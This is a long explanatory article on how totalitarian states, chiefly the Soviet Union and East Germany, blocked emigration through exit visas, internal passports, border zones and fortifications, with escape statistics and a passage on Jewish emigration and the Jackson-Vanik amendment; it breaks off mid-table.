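# Emigration barriers in totalitarian states and whether AI could seal a border completely

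## Why some states stop their people from leaving

Exit control is any law, procedure or barrier by which a state limits its own people's ability to leave. Most governments practise a little of it, such as when a court takes the passport of someone awaiting trial. A few have gone much further and treated departure itself as a crime. The Soviet Union did so between the world wars, most of communist Eastern Europe followed after 1945, and North Korea still does. Scholars often call such states totalitarian, meaning that their rulers claim authority over every part of a citizen's life, including where they live. These governments used police systems, permit rules and fortified borders to hold people in. Lüthi (2026), in *The Iron Curtain*, a short history of the socialist borders, judges that the barriers worked in a narrow sense but that hundreds of thousands still got out. AI-run surveillance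 and enforcement now raise the question of whether a government could stop everyone.

### Borders that keep people in

Most fortified borders exist to keep foreigners out. In the Migration Policy Institute's *The World Is Witnessing a Rapid Proliferation of Border Walls*, the researcher Élisabeth Vallet counted 74 border walls worldwide in early 2022, up from fewer than a dozen at the end of the Cold War, and sorted them by main purpose. Stopping immigration accounted for 32 percent, smuggling for 24 percent and terrorism for 23 percent. The other 21 percent were old front lines that had become borders. She has no category for walls that keep a state's own people in. She classes the barrier between the two Koreas as an old front line, although it is also an obstacle to North Koreans who want to go south.

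The political scientists Ron Hassner and Jason Wittenberg found that 45 of the world's 319 land borders had been fortified at some time since 1945 (*Trump's not the only one who wants a wall*, Good Authority). The state that built the barrier was on average nearly four times as rich per head as its neighbor. But in divided Germany the poorer state built the wall, to stop its people from leaving for the richer one.

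Lüthi calls the European socialist borders almost unique in modern history for this reason. Their layout showed that they were meant to keep people in. Someone leaving the country met the first obstacles well before the border line, starting with restricted zones (strips of land that only approved residents and permit holders could enter). Similar barriers stood even between communist allies. In the early 1950s, Romania's border with Hungary looked much like Hungary's border with Austria.

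Few states close the border to everybody, but many stop chosen people from leaving, and democracies have done so too. During both world wars, many governments required their own citizens to have an exit visa, which is state permission to leave, as well as a passport. The US State Department refused passports to Americans it suspected of Soviet sympathies until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1958. *No Way In or Out* (Slipowitz, White and Gorokhovskaia, 2024), a study for the democracy watchdog Freedom House, provides the best present-day count. It describes blanket prohibitions like North Korea's as rare, but found at least 55 governments restricting the movement of people they regard as threats or opponents. At least 40 of these governments used travel bans, which include both exit bans (orders that stop a named person or group from leaving) and bans on coming home. At least 38 seized,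 cancelled or withheld passports and other travel documents.

### The right to leave in international law

Article 13 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) gives everyone "the right to leave any country, including his own", and to return to their country. According to *Emigration*, Silverstein's 1974 legal study, the Soviet representative objected that all movement across a frontier had to follow the laws of the country concerned. Under the Soviet wording, a government could have abolished the right to leave by passing a law. Most delegations sided with Haiti, whose representative replied that people had moved about the world before states took their present form, and that ties of family and friendship are often stronger than ties to a government. Utrecht University's *Article 13* records that the Soviet Union abstained from the vote.

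The Declaration was a statement of principle. The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) is a binding treaty, and its Article 12 repeats the right to leave and then lists what can limit it. A restriction must have a basis in law and be consistent with the other rights in the treaty. It must also be necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. Because a restriction must meet all three conditions, a domestic statute alone is not enough, though it would have satisfied the Soviet delegate in 1948.

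*General Comment No. 27* (1999), by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, leaves very little room for exceptions to the right to leave. A restriction must be the least intrusive measure that would work, and the law may not give officials unfettered discretion. Knowing state secrets is not by itself a reason to keep someone in the country. The right to leave also includes a right to obtain a passport, because nobody can travel far without papers. The committee insists that the exception must never become the rule, which is hard to reconcile with an exit visa, since everyone then has to stay until an official agrees otherwise. In one set of *Concluding Observations*, the committee told a government to remove both the exit visa and the state-secrets clause from a pending law.

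The right to leave binds the country a person is leaving, but no other country has a general duty to let that person in. The committee interprets the right as allowing a traveller to choose a destination, subject to that state's agreement. Article 14 of the Declaration adds a right to seek and enjoy asylum from persecution, which is much narrower than a right to enter.

### Motives for blocking exit

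Governments have usually had several reasons at once. The need for labour and skills is the best documented. East Germany fortified its border because it wanted its workers to build a socialist economy, and from 1964 it let pensioners visit the West. The Soviet government also wanted foreign money. In 1930, Lüthi writes, it stopped the last emigration to the United States so that relatives already there would keep sending money home. In 1932 it raised the price of an exit visa to 500 roubles for workers and 1,000 for everyone else, payable in foreign currency.

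States also stop people from leaving for political reasons. In the late 1940s the communist governments of Yugoslavia, Hungary and Czechoslovakia closed their borders partly to keep dissidents from organising abroad. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, some states have refused passports on the grounds that the applicants would harm the country's good name. States can also prevent relatives from leaving in order to influence the behaviour of someone already abroad. Slipowitz and colleagues report that nineteen relatives of Abdullah Alaoudh, a Saudi advocate in exile whose father is in prison, are under unofficial travel bans.

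The wish to hide conditions inside the country is harder to prove, because governments have little reason to write it down. The Soviet case offers indirect evidence. From the late 1920s, Soviet leaders worried that even citizens on official missions would bring home subversive ideas, and they cut the country off. This also blocked news from getting out, at a time when peasants were fleeing the forced collectivisation of farms and Western newspapers were reporting their escapes. It is reasonable to infer, though not proven, that the leaders saw this benefit.

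Few of these motives fit the exceptions in Article 12. A government can present exile opposition as a threat to national security, but the article doesn't mention labour shortages, foreign currency or reputation. The economic motive has the most respectable defence, since a poor country that trains doctors and then loses them suffers a real harm. Silverstein partly accepts this defence. He thinks almost any single person is expendable, but he would let a state consider the combined effect of all applicants with similar skills, and would accept a temporary suspension of the right to leave in certain crises. He puts the burden of proof on the country's leaders and requires a fixed end date. A permanent ban on the whole population fails both tests. It may also backfire. The Ingles Report, a UN study of the early 1960s, warned that forbidding departure can make contented people want to leave,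 through "a sort of collective claustrophobia".

A government's motive also determines how tightly it has to close its border. One that wants to keep its workforce can tolerate some illegal exits, as Yugoslavia did in the 1950s and Hungary did from the 1960s. One that wants to conceal a famine or a prison camp can tolerate far fewer, because a single credible witness abroad may be enough to expose it.

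### The five stages of leaving

The border is the last physical obstacle, and many people's attempts to leave end long before they reach it. Leaving a closed state has five stages.

1. Preparing unseen. Anyone who means to go without permission needs a route, clothes, food and perhaps a vehicle, and has to collect them without alerting an informer. Lüthi describes people copying maps of border areas by hand in public libraries.

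2. Getting permission. The lawful way out requires a passport and often an exit visa. Officials can ask for statements from employers or relatives, charge very high fees, or simply delay. Applicants have lost their jobs, and schools have expelled their children. A person who does get permission for a short trip can refuse to come back, which is the usual form of defection, the act of leaving a state that forbids it.

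3. Reaching the border. Internal passports and checks on travellers make the journey risky, and in a restricted zone any stranger stands out.

4. Crossing it. On open ground this can mean mines, armed guards and a signal fence, whose wires raise an alarm when someone touches or cuts them. At an airport it means an officer with a list of names. Escape helpers, who get people across for conviction or for money, do much of their work here.

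5. Being accepted on the other side. Finland had agreed to hand back Soviet citizens who crossed its border, so some of those who made it kept walking until they reached Sweden. Such a handover is a forced return, and lawyers call it refoulement when the person faces persecution.

Not everyone goes through all five stages. A scientist who defects at a conference never approaches a fence, and a farmer who slips through a forest at night never applies for a visa. Along any one route, however, the chances of getting past each stage multiply. If each of the five stages stops one in five of the people who reach it, about a third of those who start will get out (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each stage stops half, about three in a hundred will.

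A state can therefore hold nearly everyone with a series of leaky barriers, none of them impressive alone. Complete closure is a different sort of task. Multiplying numbers greater than zero never produces zero, so on every route at least one stage has to stop everybody who reaches it. (With few enough attempts, a leaky system may still let nobody through in a given year, but that is partly luck.)

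### Why escape rates are hard to measure

The obvious measure of a closed border is its escape rate, the share of known escape attempts that succeed. East Germany is a fair test because its records are unusually good. Lüthi reports that, by the best estimates, the authorities arrested around 75,000 citizens between 1961 and 1989 for preparing or attempting to escape, and over 40,000 people crossed the fortified borders. Dividing the crossings by the total of arrests and crossings gives an escape rate of about 35 percent.

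That figure does not measure the chance of getting over the fence, because the arrests include people whom the police caught while they were still preparing. It also combines very different routes. Of about 5,600 East Germans who tried to cross the Baltic Sea, around 900, or 16 percent, succeeded. No single office counted both outcomes. The closed state's police record arrests and the receiving country's authorities record arrivals, each by their own definitions. Someone who escapes on the third try after two arrests can count as three attempts. Where the closed state is the only source, there is reason to doubt its totals. An internal Albanian government report from 1990 put the number of people who had fled since 1944 at 13,602, of whom 988 had died, and refugees' families thought both numbers too low.

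A larger problem is that the figures omit people who never try to escape. Lüthi mentions one, an elderly family friend in East Berlin who would not go anywhere near the border because everybody knew that the guards would shoot. Suppose two borders each have 1,000 people who would like to leave. At the first, fear keeps 900 at home, 100 try and 50 succeed, an escape rate of 50 percent. At the second, all 1,000 try and 200 succeed, a rate of 20 percent. The first border is tighter despite its higher escape rate, because it lets out a quarter as many people. Tightening a border can even raise the rate, if only the best-prepared people still dare to try.

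Hassner and Wittenberg faced a similar difficulty with barriers against immigrants, because governments have little incentive to publish the figures and nobody can observe the same border in the same years without its fence. In practice, researchers can look at arrivals and arrests together. If arrivals fall while arrests rise, the guards are probably catching more people. If both fall, either fear is keeping people at home or fewer of them want to leave. Distinguishing between the two requires other evidence, such as applications to emigrate or interviews with people who got out.

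### How the chance to leave protects people

People who escape a totalitarian state get away from prison, hunger or worse. They also become witnesses for the outside world, often the only ones their government cannot silence directly. Escape may also help people who stay, because rulers who could lose their doctors and engineers have a reason to treat them better. The economist Albert Hirschman developed this idea using the terms "exit", for leaving a failing organisation or state, and "voice", for protesting within it. Few people need to leave for this to work, as long as the rulers believe that many could. Rulers may also be glad to see their critics go, in which case open borders protect both the critics and the government.

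## The Soviet Union: passports, border zones and defectors

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in late 1917 and issued rules on passports and exit permits almost at once, but could not enforce them. Townspeople left first, then the defeated "Whites" of the civil war. By mid-1921 the government had given up on these people. According to Lüthi, it took citizenship away from 1.5 million refugees who would not apply for a Soviet passport, and it barred the few who accepted one and came home from ever leaving again. Fifteen years later hardly anyone could get out, with or without papers. The government had closed the border in stages, with very few fences for most of that time.

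### Closing the legal way out

For most of the 1920s a Soviet citizen could travel abroad with a passport, an exit visa and permission to enter another country, and almost 200,000 did so between 1921 and 1926. The government held numbers down mainly by making passports expensive. By 1926 a passport cost a worker 200 roubles, about three months' wages, and everyone else 300. From 1924 travellers who refused to return lost their citizenship, but this was a weak deterrent to people who had already decided to stay abroad.

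In 1928 the government ended nearly all private travel and emigration. It had just completed agreements with neighbouring states on borders and citizenship that closed loopholes people had used to leave, and it wanted every available worker for its industrial programme. After that, most people who went abroad were trusted citizens on official business.

The penalties for leaving without papers rose as the legal route closed. Under the criminal code of 1922, an illegal crossing could bring a fine or up to six months of forced labour or prison. From 1934 prosecutors could charge it as treason. In 1936 the ordinary penalty became one to three years in a labour camp, with no option of a fine.

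The border itself was slower to change. In 1923 the government marked out nested belts along the whole land and sea frontier, 4 metres, 500 metres, 7.5 kilometres and 22 kilometres deep. Martin (1998), in *The Origins of Soviet Ethnic Cleansing*, writes that the secret police drafted the decree and could search and seize without limit anywhere in the widest belt. In January 1925 the Party leadership set the border guard at only 31,500, with 30 percent of them facing the Baltic states, Poland and Romania. That stretch ran for about 3,000 kilometres, so it had roughly three guards per kilometre, including those off duty. American press reports from 1932 still described a western border with many patrols and hardly any fortification, and people kept crossing between the patrols.

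### Flight from the collective farms

The forced collectivisation of farms put much greater strain on this arrangement. In September 1929 ethnic German peasants, most of them Mennonites (members of a Protestant church), began coming to Moscow to demand exit visas. Foreign correspondents found about 4,500 of them in the suburbs. They had sold or abandoned everything they owned and wanted to go to Canada. The newspaper stories caused a scandal in Germany, which made the Soviet government waver. Martin reports that it let 5,461 people leave, a little over a third of the total, and then sent the other 9,730 back to their home districts.

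Soviet Poles tried something similar in early 1930, marching towards the Polish border in crowds of up to 2,000 to demand permission to emigrate. Others crossed quietly, and Polish statistics show illegal entries from the Soviet Union rising fivefold within a year, to over 2,500, although some of them were Soviet couriers and not refugees. Poland announced that it would keep its border open and set up camps. In the east, hundreds of peasants a day were reaching Harbin in northern Manchuria by the spring of 1930. Kazakh nomads fled to Xinjiang in western China. Many got through, but Soviet guards killed thousands of them in 1930 and 1931.

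The best-known killings took place on the Dniester, the river between Soviet Ukraine and Romania. *Destitute on both sides of the Dniestr* (Snihyr, Eurozine, 2026) describes how, at about eleven o'clock on the night of 23 February 1932, Soviet guards spotted 62 people crossing the icy river on foot. The guards fired machine guns and threw grenades, killing 40. All the survivors had gunshot wounds, and some died within days. Lüthi estimates that hundreds died trying to cross the river between 1931 and 1933 and thousands were arrested, but that thousands more probably reached Romania.

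Refugees who got across were still not safe, because Romanian guards suspected many of them of being Soviet spies and were generally keen to hand them back. Attitudes changed for a while after the February shooting. Romania's prime minister appealed to the League of Nations, the Paris newspaper *Le Journal* printed ten reports from the river, and the League's refugee office provided some money, mostly as loans. By the summer of 1932 the outside world had largely lost interest, just as Soviet officials began confiscating the harvest on a huge scale. In 1933 Édouard Herriot, a former French prime minister, visited a town 12 kilometres from the Romanian border where at least 200 people had starved the previous winter. The secret police showed him a model farm with well-fed peasants. Refugees who escaped had by then been describing the hunger for more than a year, but many Western politicians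 had come to want Soviet help against Hitler and preferred not to hear it.

### Control of movement inside the country

Shooting people at the river was a last resort. A border patrol had perhaps one night to catch a runaway, while railway staff, employers and village officials had days or weeks to notice a stranger. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of kilometres of frontier, and it was much cheaper to stop people from getting near it.

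The Bolsheviks had been restricting where people could live since 1917. *Kilometres 51 and 101*, by Vronska, Stiazhkina and Jones, describes a punishment known as "minus six", which barred a person from Moscow, Petrograd, Kharkiv, Kyiv, Odesa and Rostov. Courts and police added border provinces to the list for some offenders, including Ukrainian rebels in 1923. The system often failed because people could fake the papers and officials lost track of the files.

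The internal passport was an attempt to do the same for the whole population. Gregory, in *Lenin's Brain*, dates the decree to 27 December 1932. It required people in the most important cities and industrial centres to register and obtain a passport, and it ordered those who did not qualify to leave. After the announcement, some 400,000 people fled the cities in the first half of 1933. According to a review in H-Soz-Kult, the passport went together with a registered home address, the *propiska*, without which nobody could find a job. People without passports could not settle in cities, industrial districts or border zones. Most villagers had no passport, and according to UNITED24 Media's *USSR's Hidden Slavery* they did not receive one until 1974. Kessler (2023) points out that for most of the country's existence, Soviet citizens could not freely go abroad or move within the country.

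The timing suggests that these inland controls caused much of the fall in escapes. In August 1932 the secret police reportedly cleared a 20-kilometre belt along the western border of its residents and unnecessary buildings, and in May 1933 they widened it to 60 kilometres in places. Lüthi thinks this explains why Western newspapers then reported fewer escapes. Systematic fortification of the border line began only in 1935, too late to have caused the fall. The evidence for the inland controls is not conclusive, because the shootings had frightened people and famine had left many too weak to travel.

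In late 1934 the government added a restricted zone, the "forbidden border zone", which was officially 7.5 kilometres deep but reached up to 90 kilometres near Leningrad. Fitzroy Maclean, a young British diplomat, rode into the zone near the Persian border in 1937 and soon had a pistol and half a dozen rifles pointed at him. He got away with a warning, but a Soviet citizen would have faced one to three years in prison.

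The government also removed whole communities. In the 1920s it had given the Poles, Germans and Finns of the border regions their own schools and districts, partly to impress their relatives abroad. Martin argues that the emigration movements of 1929 and 1930 helped destroy this policy because they showed that people felt more drawn to the countries across the border than to the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders began to treat family ties abroad as a sign of disloyalty. In February and March 1935 the police deported about 41,650 people from the border districts of Kiev and Vinnitsa provinces. Poles and Germans made up a few percent of the population there but 57 percent of the deportees. By the end of 1936 about half the Poles and Germans of the Ukrainian border regions had gone, along with some 30 percent of the Finns around Leningrad.

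In the Far East the police went further and deported every Korean they could find, 171,781 people by the end of October 1937. A senior police official had argued that even a few thousand left behind would resent the deportation of their relatives and be easy for Japan to recruit. Demobilised soldiers took over many of the farms. The main reason for the deportations was fear of spies and war, but they also made escape harder by removing the people most likely to help others escape, who had relatives across the border, spoke the language and knew the paths.

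### The border after 1945

Victory in the Second World War moved the frontier hundreds of kilometres west, and Stalin's government rebuilt the same system there. It demanded the return of all Soviet citizens scattered across Europe by the war. In 1947 it banned marriage to foreigners, and it stopped hundreds of Soviet citizens married to Western diplomats, journalists and others from leaving with their spouses. CIA reports from the early 1950s describe a ploughed strip 10 to 15 metres wide with barbed wire, electric fences, watchtowers and trip wires. A tightly controlled area extended up to 32 kilometres behind the strip, and a further region could extend another 80 kilometres beyond that. The Soviet Union had 223,000 border guards in 1953, seven times as many as in 1925.

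People still got across. In the late 1940s some repeatedly dodged the guards at night to reach Turkey, and Lüthi notes frequent escapes there even in later decades, when the fences carried high voltage. Stalin's successors took down part of the fortifications and cut the number of guards, but the restrictions later increased again. By 1989 the restricted border regions covered 3.6 million square kilometres, about a sixth of the country. Soviet engineers also supplied the alarm system that Hungary used on its border.

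### Trusted travellers who stayed abroad

Border fences could not stop people from defecting once the state had sent them abroad. The Soviet Union needed diplomats, merchant sailors and trade officials, and it wanted foreign audiences to see its dancers and musicians. It also allowed some tourism to Eastern Europe from 1955 and to the non-socialist world from the early 1960s. Soviet soldiers in occupied Germany frequently defected to West Berlin until the Berlin Wall, which Nikita Khrushchev approved in July 1961, closed that route.

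Anyone hoping to travel abroad first needed a character reference from their workplace, signed by the manager, the Party secretary and the head of the union branch. A Party commission then questioned the applicant, and the KGB, as the secret police were now called, checked its files. Officials preferred people with a spouse and children, who stayed at home as security for the traveller's return. Those who passed usually travelled in groups that included a KGB officer or an informer, and they had to avoid going out alone. Under the treason law of 1934, if a soldier fled abroad, the adults in his household faced five years' exile in Siberia, even if they had known nothing of his plans. Later governments punished families less openly, through their jobs and education, and by refusing to let them join the defector.

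The case of Rudolf Nureyev shows how these safeguards worked and how they could fail. In 1961 he was a 23-year-old soloist with Leningrad's Kirov Ballet. He was single and known for disobedience, which made him a poor risk, but the company wanted him on stage for its Paris season. He broke the rules there almost every night by going out with French friends, and the KGB officers travelling with the dancers reported him to Moscow. On 16 June, while the company was waiting at Le Bourget airport for a flight to London, its managers told him that he would fly to Moscow instead to dance at the Kremlin. Nureyev took this to mean that he would never travel again.

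Clara Saint, one of Nureyev's French friends, hurried to the airport and found the police. They told her they could not fetch him and that he would have to come to them voluntarily. She passed this on while pretending to say goodbye. Nureyev walked the few steps to two plainclothes officers and said he wanted to stay. The Soviet minders tried to pull him back, and the French police stopped them. The police then left him alone in a room to think it over, and he asked for asylum. A week later he was dancing in Paris with another company. A Soviet court convicted him of treason in his absence and sentenced him to seven years. He did not see his mother again until 1987, when she was dying.

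Most of the system had worked as intended. The minders had identified the right man, and their superiors had ordered him home in time, but the minders could not use force in a French airport with French police watching. A defection could fail at the last stage if the host country gave way. In November 1970 Simas Kudirka, a Lithuanian sailor, jumped from a Soviet ship onto an American coastguard vessel off Massachusetts. The American officers let Soviet crewmen come aboard and drag him back, and he received a ten-year sentence. He was released in 1974, after supporters established that he had a claim to American citizenship through his mother. Minders could not stop a pilot who flew alone. In 1976 Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan, leaving a wife and son behind.

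### Jewish emigration and the education tax

Few people defected from the Soviet Union, and from the late 1960s the main way out was legal emigration. Jews had campaigned for the right to leave since Stalin's death, and the authorities began to let more of them go, especially after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. About 300,000 people emigrated during the 1970s, the vast majority of them Jews, along with some Germans and Armenians.

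Emigration was selective. Officials could refuse anyone permission to leave and rarely had to explain why. Those they turned down became known as refuseniks. Many lost their jobs after applying and then lived under threat of arrest, sometimes for years. Silverstein illustrates the officials' reasoning with a hypothetical chemist whom the ministry refuses because he advised on a sensitive project eight years earlier and might now help Israel against the Arab states. Military service could also expose young men to secrets, giving officials a reason to keep them in the country. An analysis in the Reagan Library found that few Jews got out of Moscow and Leningrad, while far more than a proportionate share came from outlying areas. Observers generally assumed that the government was letting less educated people go to limit the loss of skills.

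On 3 August 1972 the visa offices posted new charges that required emigrants with a degree to repay the cost of their education. The charge was 4,500 to 12,000 roubles depending on the diploma, with thousands more for a higher degree, while a young engineer earned 100 to 120 roubles a month. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a chapter by a former activist, calculates that the family of one prominent scientist, Benjamin Levich, would have owed over 100,000 roubles. Emigrants already gave up their property and pensions, which one Moscow economist calculated were worth more than the tax. This weakens any argument that the government was owed the money because it had paid for their training.

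In Washington, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to a trade bill that President Richard Nixon wanted. It denied normal tariff treatment and government-backed credit to communist countries that refused their citizens the right to emigrate or charged them heavily to leave. Jackson formally introduced it in the Senate on 16 March 1973. Four days later the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, discussed the problem, and a transcript survives.

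The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was annoyed because the tax threatened his coming visit to the United States and brought in very little. He read out figures showing that 28,816 Jews had left in 1972 and that 912 of them had paid a total of 4.4 million roubles. That is about 4,850 roubles each, more than three years of a young engineer's pay. "Why do we need this million?" he asked of the latest receipts. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, warned that doctors and engineers were leaving and that even academicians were now applying to leave. The meeting agreed to stop collecting the tax but leave the law on the books, and collection ended the next day. Brezhnev wanted officials to hear of the change only by word of mouth. He also made clear that top scientists and some other specialists should still stay.

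### Did outside pressure raise or lower the numbers?

The transcript is strong evidence that a threat from abroad could change Soviet policy within days. It is weaker evidence of the amendment's own effect, since the amendment became law only in January 1975. The yearly departure figures below come from *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, an article by the Jewish news agency JTA, except those for 1990 and 1991, which come from an encyclopedia entry, *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*.

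| Year | Jews leaving the Soviet Union | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | almost 35,000 | Politburo drops the education tax |
| 1975 | 13,221 | Amendment becomes law |
| 1977 | 16,736 | |
| 1978 | nearly 29,000 | Moscow seeks trade benefits |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | under 22,000 | |
| 1982 | 2,688 | |
| 1984 | 896 | |
| 1986 | 914 | |
| 1987 | 7,250 by early December | Missile treaty with the United States |
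| 1990 | 213,042 | Moscow again seeks trade benefits |
| 1991 | 179,720 | |

Critics of the amendment point to the drop in departures to 13,221. Nixon maintained for years afterwards that Soviet leaders would concede more in private than in public, and an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1988) argued that a more flexible approach would have served Soviet Jews better. This criticism has some merit, because Jackson had turned down a private settlement. After the Politburo dropped the tax, he kept pressing for free emigration in general and at one point proposed a quota of 60,000 people a year. But departures had already fallen to about 20,000 in 1974, while Congress was still debating the law.

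Another vote in Congress may have done more damage. Senator Adlai Stevenson III won a limit of $300 million over four years on credits to the Soviet Union, whose leaders had hoped for as much as $40 billion. The Soviet leaders then rejected the whole trade agreement and made emigration harder. Jackson's plan depended on offering a large reward for open borders, and Stevenson's limit had removed most of that reward, so 1975 is a poor test of whether the plan could have worked.

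The amendment's supporters point out that emigration rose sharply in 1978 and 1979 and again from 1989 to 1991, both times when Moscow wanted trade and other benefits from the United States. But the law was also in force while emigration fell to 896, so it cannot explain the swings by itself. They follow relations between the two governments more closely. The Helsinki Commission hearing *Religious Persecution in USSR Part 1* (1985) treated the collapse in departures as a reason to step up the American campaign, although it could equally have suggested that the pressure had stopped working. According to Nativ Education's *Anat Zalmanson-Kuznetsov*, scholars remain divided between those who credit the amendment with drawing attention to Soviet Jews and those who think it hindered emigration and weakened American bargaining power.

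Pressure probably helped when Soviet leaders wanted something that Washington was able and willing to give, and did little otherwise. Even the surge of 1990 is hard to credit to the amendment alone, because by then Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening controls on Soviet citizens generally. In October 1989 the KGB had announced plans to simplify border-crossing rules and cut the restricted border regions by 90 percent.

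## East Germany: where escape attempts failed

East Germans who wanted to leave had a great advantage over Soviet citizens because they could go to the western part of their own country, where people spoke their language and, from 1949, the government treated them as full citizens. Before then, British and American occupation forces had sent tens of thousands of them back, but afterwards they seldom had trouble being accepted. East Germany therefore had to stop people on its own side of the border. Its army and secret police counted the attempts they defeated, and their counts make it possible to tell how far most people got.

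### The gap in Berlin

The victors of the Second World War split Germany into four occupation zones. They split Berlin in the same way, although it lay deep inside the Soviet zone. In 1949 the Soviet zone became East Germany and the other three became West Germany. West Berlin, made up of the city's three western sectors, was then surrounded by East Germany.

Lüthi estimates that at least 2.75 million people left the East for the West between 1945 and 1961. Hertle and Sälter's article on the border deaths, *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze*, puts the number at about three and a half million. Most of those who left were young, and they were better educated than average. East Germany's population fell from 18.4 million in 1950 to 17.1 million in 1961, despite births and immigration.

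East Germany fortified its 1,393-kilometre border with West Germany in May 1952, on Stalin's orders. The government put up barbed wire, ploughed a strip along the border to show footprints and declared a restricted zone 5 kilometres deep. In an operation called "Vermin", it expelled almost 8,400 residents of the zone whom it considered unreliable. Another 6,400 fled west before the police could move them. The government also put up obstacles between West Berlin and the surrounding countryside, but left open the 43-kilometre border between East and West Berlin.

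Hundreds of thousands of Berliners crossed the line between East and West Berlin every day to work, shop or see relatives, and the underground and suburban trains ran across it. Anyone who could reach East Berlin could take a train to the West. Police checked travellers on the roads into the city and on some of the trains, but 189,530 refugees registered in West Berlin in the 13 months to June 1953. Moscow had refused East Germany's request to close the line early in 1953. Almost 900,000 more people registered in West Berlin between June 1955 and August 1961.

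In January 1961 the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, told Khrushchev that the loss of people to the West had brought the economy close to breaking point. The Soviets approved closing the border on 20 July. In the early hours of Sunday 13 August, 20,000 police, soldiers and auxiliaries took up positions along the 43-kilometre border between East and West Berlin and began to block the streets with barbed wire, and trains stopped crossing. For a few weeks people jumped into West Berlin from the windows of houses on the border, until the authorities bricked up the windows and evicted more than 3,000 residents. The number of people escaping fell from over 30,000 in July to around 1,000 a month six months later.

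### The border from the inside out

The barriers reached their full extent around 1980. The outer fence, which Western visitors saw and photographed, was nearly the last obstacle an escaping East German would reach.

The first danger was at home, where a colleague or neighbour might report the plan to the secret police, the Ministry for State Security (MfS, or Stasi). The second was the journey to the border, which most would-be escapers made by train, according to a 1969 East German police thesis cited in *Verwundet geborgen* (Schmole 2015), a study of people wounded at the border. The police seized maps, wire cutters, binoculars and bandages from them.

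The restricted zone came next, with checkpoints on the roads into it. Residents lived under a curfew and could not freely visit other villages in the zone. The authorities expected them to report strangers and unfamiliar cars, and recruited some as volunteer "border helpers" to patrol. In 1967 the mayor of Kella, a village in Thuringia, boasted that local civilians had made nearly two-thirds of that year's border arrests.

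The signal fence stood 500 to 1,000 metres short of the border line. It was only 2 metres high and easy enough to climb, and its alarm often malfunctioned. The guarded strip behind it had watchtowers, bunkers, floodlights and dogs chained to long cables. A patrol road let guards drive quickly to the site of an alarm. Six metres of bare raked earth ran beside the outer fence, and guards checked it for footprints. Even when they were too late to catch anyone, they used the prints to work out where and at what hours people were crossing, and so where to send more patrols.

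Schmole writes that army engineers also laid more than a million mines in the strip, along about 800 kilometres of the border, between 1961 and 1983. From the early 1970s they mounted some 60,000 SM-70s on the outer fence. An SM-70 was a metal cone holding 110 grams of TNT and about 80 sharp steel cubes. When someone touched a tripwire, it fired the cubes along the fence and could kill at 25 metres or more. The fence was steel mesh, 3 to 4 metres high, with holes too small for fingers. Anyone who got over it still had to cross a strip of open East German ground, in view of the towers.

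Mines also endangered the army. Of the 253 people prosecutors counted as injured by mines, 101 were border soldiers, according to Hertle and Sälter. Floods could carry mines to unexpected places. In February 1975, according to records at Freie Universität Berlin, an East German army engineer stepped on a mine that had probably washed up. The blast tore off his lower leg and threw him about 4 metres into West Germany. Many stretches of the border had no mines, and the secret police tried to hide this. Freie Universität Berlin's *Study* (2017) describes a Stasi unit setting off practice explosives on unmined stretches, followed by cries for help and an ambulance driving to the border and back, so that people in nearby towns would think the ground was deadly.

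The Berlin border had the concrete wall, a signal fence and a cleared strip, but no mines, because the government feared for its reputation.

### The army's study of 4,956 attempts

At the end of the 1970s the East German army reviewed every attempt it knew of to cross the border with West Germany between 1 January 1974 and 30 November 1979. Jürgen Ritter and Peter Joachim Lapp give the results in *Die Grenze* (2007), their history of the border.

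| Outcome | People | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested in the restricted zone | 3,984 | 80.4% |
| Stopped at the signal fence or beyond | 743 | 15.0% |
| Got across | 229 | 4.6% |

These three figures add up to 4,956. The study also lists 205 people caught at the signal fence, 48 stopped by ground mines, 43 by SM-70s and 67 whom guards shot or arrested at the outer fence. Counting these people separately would bring the total to 5,319, which is too high, so they are almost certainly among the 743. That leaves 380 whom guards arrested elsewhere in the strip.

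Four out of five people who tried to escape were arrested before they reached a fence. The People's Police, the ordinary police force, made these arrests with help from residents who kept watch for them. Mines of both kinds stopped 91 people in six years, fewer than 2 percent of those who tried.

The fences, mines and guards also stopped most of the people who got through the restricted zone. Of those 972 people, 229 crossed the border, or about 24 percent. One person in five got through the zone, and about one in 22 got through both the zone and the border barriers. If everyone had reached the signal fence and got past it and the outer barriers at the same 24 percent rate, nearly 1,200 would have escaped. The true number would probably have been lower, since the people arrested early were presumably less well prepared. However, the study could not count people who stayed at home because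 they feared the fences and mines.

The study also allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of mine. Ground mines stopped 48 people, about a third of the total, while 89 got through a minefield and over the fence. SM-70s stopped 43 people, nearly four-fifths, while 12 got past. These numbers are small and leave out people whom guards caught before they reached a mine. But the SM-70s protected only some stretches of the border, and 129 people, more than half of all who escaped, crossed where there were no mines.

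Schmole describes two boys from a children's home in Rehna, in the north, who were among the minority who got through the restricted zone. In September 1976 they studied maps in a library and told the suspicious librarian that they were preparing for a school lesson. They slipped out at night, walked 11 kilometres to a village near the border and hid in the woods by day. Shortly after midnight on 15 September they reached the border strip and walked into a minefield without noticing it. A mine exploded and badly injured both of them, and one needed an emergency operation.

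The restricted zone was less effective against the people who lived in it. An MfS report on 1961 covered 1,946 people whose escapes into West Germany investigators could reconstruct. Of these, 1,183, or 61 percent, had lived inside the zone. They needed no permit to enter it, and nobody took them for strangers. This helps explain why the government expelled another 3,175 people from the zone after the Wall went up. The success rate among outsiders was probably even lower than the overall rate.

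### Why the escape counts disagree

The army's figure of 229 escapes in six years looks far too low compared with the better-known yearly count. *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the number of people who escaped through the border fortifications each year and the number who fled through third countries or by other means.

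| Year | Through the fortifications | Through third countries and by other means |
|---|---|---|
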